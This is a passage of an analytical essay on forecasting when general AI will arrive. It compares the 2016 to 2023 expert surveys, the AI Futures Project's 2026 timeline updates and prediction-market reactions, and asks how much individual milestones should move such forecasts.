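A forecaster can also correct for the same mistake twice. Steinhardt was far too cautious about MATH in 2021, changed his approach, and then made forecasts for 2023 that were close to the results. If he had raised them further to correct for the old error, his MATH forecast, which was already slightly too high, would have been worse. The case for a correction is strongest where people who knew about the earlier surprises still made recent forecasts that were too low. By late 2026 that was true of mathematics, hard programming problems and company revenue, but not of employment or economic growth.

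### When a milestone tells us something about general AI

A milestone is evidence that general AI is near only if the milestone was more likely to happen if general AI is near than if it is far away. Deep Blue's chess victory fails this test. Its methods were of little use outside chess, and they would have worked at about the same time whether general AI was 20 years away or 200.

A method that works on many tasks is better evidence about progress on other tasks. When language models improved on MMLU, the same model was answering questions on 57 subjects. AlphaGo falls between Deep Blue and these language models. The kind of neural network it used had already worked on images, so its success was stronger evidence than Deep Blue's, but DeepMind had a large team working on a single game.

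Some tasks also suit AI unusually well. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and determine who won every one, and a mathematical system can check its proofs with Lean. Success on these tasks is good evidence about other work that a computer can check easily, but weaker evidence about running a company or nursing a patient, even if the method is general. This is the main reason people who were equally astonished by the Riemann proof disagree about what it means.

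The milestone may also help bring about the outcome being forecast. If AI can do AI research, it may bring other abilities forward, whatever its score on other tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. On the assumption that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%, which must be the superforecasters' figure because the experts were already above it.

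The superforecasters' odds of rapid acceleration rose from about 0.087 to 0.22, which implies that they considered the milestone about two and a half times as likely if acceleration was coming as if it wasn't. They would treat the milestone as strong evidence but still think acceleration unlikely. The report gives reasons for caution, including that researchers have to manage unclear goals and that it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm helped.

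Questions of this kind record, before the event, how much forecasters think it should change their forecast. If AI reaches the milestone and the superforecasters then say 50%, either they have learned something else or they are reacting more strongly than they thought they should. Without the earlier answer, it is hard to tell a sensible update from an overreaction.

The definition of general AI also matters. High-level machine intelligence requires machines to do every task, so it arrives only when they can do the last one. If a researcher expects delicate physical work to hold machines back until 2060, a program that writes a bestseller in 2034 instead of 2059 does not change that date.

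### The 2019 survey

Researchers may have been reasoning like this in 2019, when their milestone dates changed a lot but their general dates hardly did. Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. They received 524 responses and could use the forecasts of 296.

Zhang and colleagues could compare forecasts for 18 milestones with those from 2016, and the date moved earlier for 13 of them. The forecast date for AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved 25 years earlier. The date for doing well in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for university students, moved 29 years earlier, and the date for proving theorems worthy of leading journals moved 12 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may explain the change for the bestseller, but they did not ask respondents for their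 reasons.

Researchers surveyed in 2019 gave an even chance that machines would match or exceed humans in general by 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey when the team analysed both in the same way. Forecasts may still have moved slightly later, because the two groups forecast different things. The 2016 researchers forecast high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. Most of the 2019 researchers forecast machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. That is easier to achieve, so the date should have been earlier if opinion had stayed the same.

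The team also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016 and could match the answers of 49. When these researchers answered the original question again, their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, because the group was too small to rule out chance. It is still the only direct evidence in these surveys of how the same researchers changed their forecasts, and it gives no sign that three years of progress made them expect general AI sooner.

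Researchers' dates for milestones did not correlate significantly with their dates for machine intelligence. Each person forecast only three milestones, so the test could have missed a weak link. But if researchers had based their forecasts of machine intelligence mainly on tasks like these, we would expect to see a correlation.

The wording of the question affected forecasts more than three years of progress did. Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for the probability within a given number of years. Grace and her colleagues had found a similar difference in 2016. A researcher's answer of 2060 may therefore be much less firm than it sounds, and small changes in it probably mean little.

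### The jump between 2022 and 2023

Dates for high-level machine intelligence stayed almost the same for six years and then moved by more than a decade in one.

| Survey | Respondents used | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061, or 2058 in the 2019 team's analysis | 42 to 45 |
| 2019 | 289 | 2060, with the easier definition | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060, depending on the analysis | 37 or 38 |
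| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) described the wait as about eight years shorter than in 2016. Six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only about two years earlier. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that this date had moved 13 years earlier since the previous survey. The date for the full automation of every occupation had moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

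The AI Impacts survey asked when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone used them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says full automation comes later because companies must also put the machines to use, but this doesn't fit the survey's definition. So most of the gap of nearly 70 years between the two dates probably reflects how people respond to the questions.

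ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and are the obvious explanation for the shift, but the evidence is circumstantial. Different people answered each time, nobody asked them why they chose their dates, and we can't separate the effects of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the sudden public attention to AI.

The pattern is also the reverse of 2019, when forecasts for the milestones moved a lot and the date for general AI didn't. In 2023 the milestone forecasts moved by only one year on average, while the date for general AI moved by 13. If researchers had reasoned step by step from particular abilities to general AI, they should have moved the milestones more. They may instead have taken ChatGPT as evidence of how broadly the method applies. A model that can attempt almost any written task makes general AI seem closer, even if the date for each separate task changes little.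 The researchers may also just have been influenced by the mood at the time.

The exact size of the shift depends on how analysts fit and combine the answers, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). But analyses disagree about the 2022 date by only one or two years, which is much less than the 13-year shift.

### Dates since then

AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers again in 2024, and summed up their answers in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. But the date for at least one hard task was later than in 2023, as Todd's figures for the Millennium problems showed. Early in 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still gave 2047 as the most recent date from a large expert survey. It put the central estimates of prediction markets, and of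 models based on trends in computing power and investment, in the 2030s.

Forecasters who follow AI closely tend to give earlier dates, and they have moved those dates both earlier and later. Half the people in AI Digest's survey expected machines to beat humans at every cognitive task, excluding physical work, by 2030. Metaculus's median date for general AI moved later by three and a half years, to October 2033, in a year when AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, though part of the move may be due to new forecasters joining the question.

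OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score while AI Digest was still collecting forecasts of the best score on that benchmark. Some people answered before the announcement and others after, so the change in forecasts can be linked quite closely to it. Judging by the two groups' errors, the announcement raised forecasts by about 40 points, when 30 would have been right. Much of the rise was automatic, because the best score could no longer be below 24%. The groups may also have differed in other ways, but the gap between their forecasts is too large for that to be the main reason.

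The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, publishes its reasons whenever it changes its forecast dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The reasons were that METR had revised its time horizons, new models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

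He also shortened the tasks he thought an automated coder must be able to complete 80% of the time, from those that take a person three years to those that take one, because of the "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6. This removes about 1.6 doublings in task length, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. By this rough calculation, his impression of a single model accounts for about a third of the change in his forecast. The real share may be smaller, since the group's model allows the doublings to speed up.

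In August the same group reported that its forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. By then AI had disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, which mathematicians found remarkable. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) instead discuss how much AI speeds up programmers and how much money it earns. Both are closer to the path from today's AI to automated research than mathematical results are.

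The large change on 10 November was mainly a response to METR's report that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, largely because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most optimistic version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, so the surprisal of the speed-up was at least 4.6 bits.

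All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most optimistic of them, had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

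One of their methods applies Bayes' rule by computer. Their model produces thousands of possible futures, each with different assumptions, and they discarded the ones that did not match METR's estimate. In the rest, the median arrival date of the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median became later, because progress had then grown less steeply than in most of the remaining futures. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

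This is a large update from evidence that bears directly on the question, but it depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimates. Tadepalli's allowance for Anthropic's extra computing power would also reduce AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. And when a model gave an event less than a 4% chance, the model itself may be wrong, and then the few futures that remain after filtering may not be a good guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

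They published this ten days before the Riemann proof, so the proof cannot have caused it. The clearest movement after the proof was in forecasts about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz reports that the chance of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% on a real-money prediction market within about a week.

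The rise implies that traders thought the news was at least 19 times as likely if an answer to P versus NP was coming soon as if it wasn't. That is a lot to conclude from a proof in a different branch of mathematics, and Mowshowitz called the new price an overreaction. He also thought the earlier 5% was too low, so part of the rise may have been a correction. He found the 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days too high, but the odds for 2029 and later too low.

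### Do accurate forecasters have different long-run views?

If people who forecast the near future well also agreed about the distant future, we could give their views more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with its 2022 tournament. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the questions with known answers and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100, including those from AI. None of the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

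The test had limited power because many of the questions whose answers were known had nothing to do with AI, and the participants differed little in accuracy. Skill varied much more outside the tournament, where the typical score among educated members of the public would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. A moderate link between skill and long-run views could therefore exist without showing up among the participants, who were all fairly good.

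Epoch AI likewise found that people in AI Digest's survey who expected high-level machine intelligence early were no more accurate about 2025 than the rest.

Bayes' rule may explain both findings. Two people can disagree completely about 2100 and still give almost the same probabilities for next year's benchmark scores. Whatever the scores are, they then give little reason to favour one person's view over the other's. To learn who is right, forecasters would have to find events in the next few years that one side thinks likely and the other does not, and record both probabilities in advance. In 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute will have another chance to look for a link.
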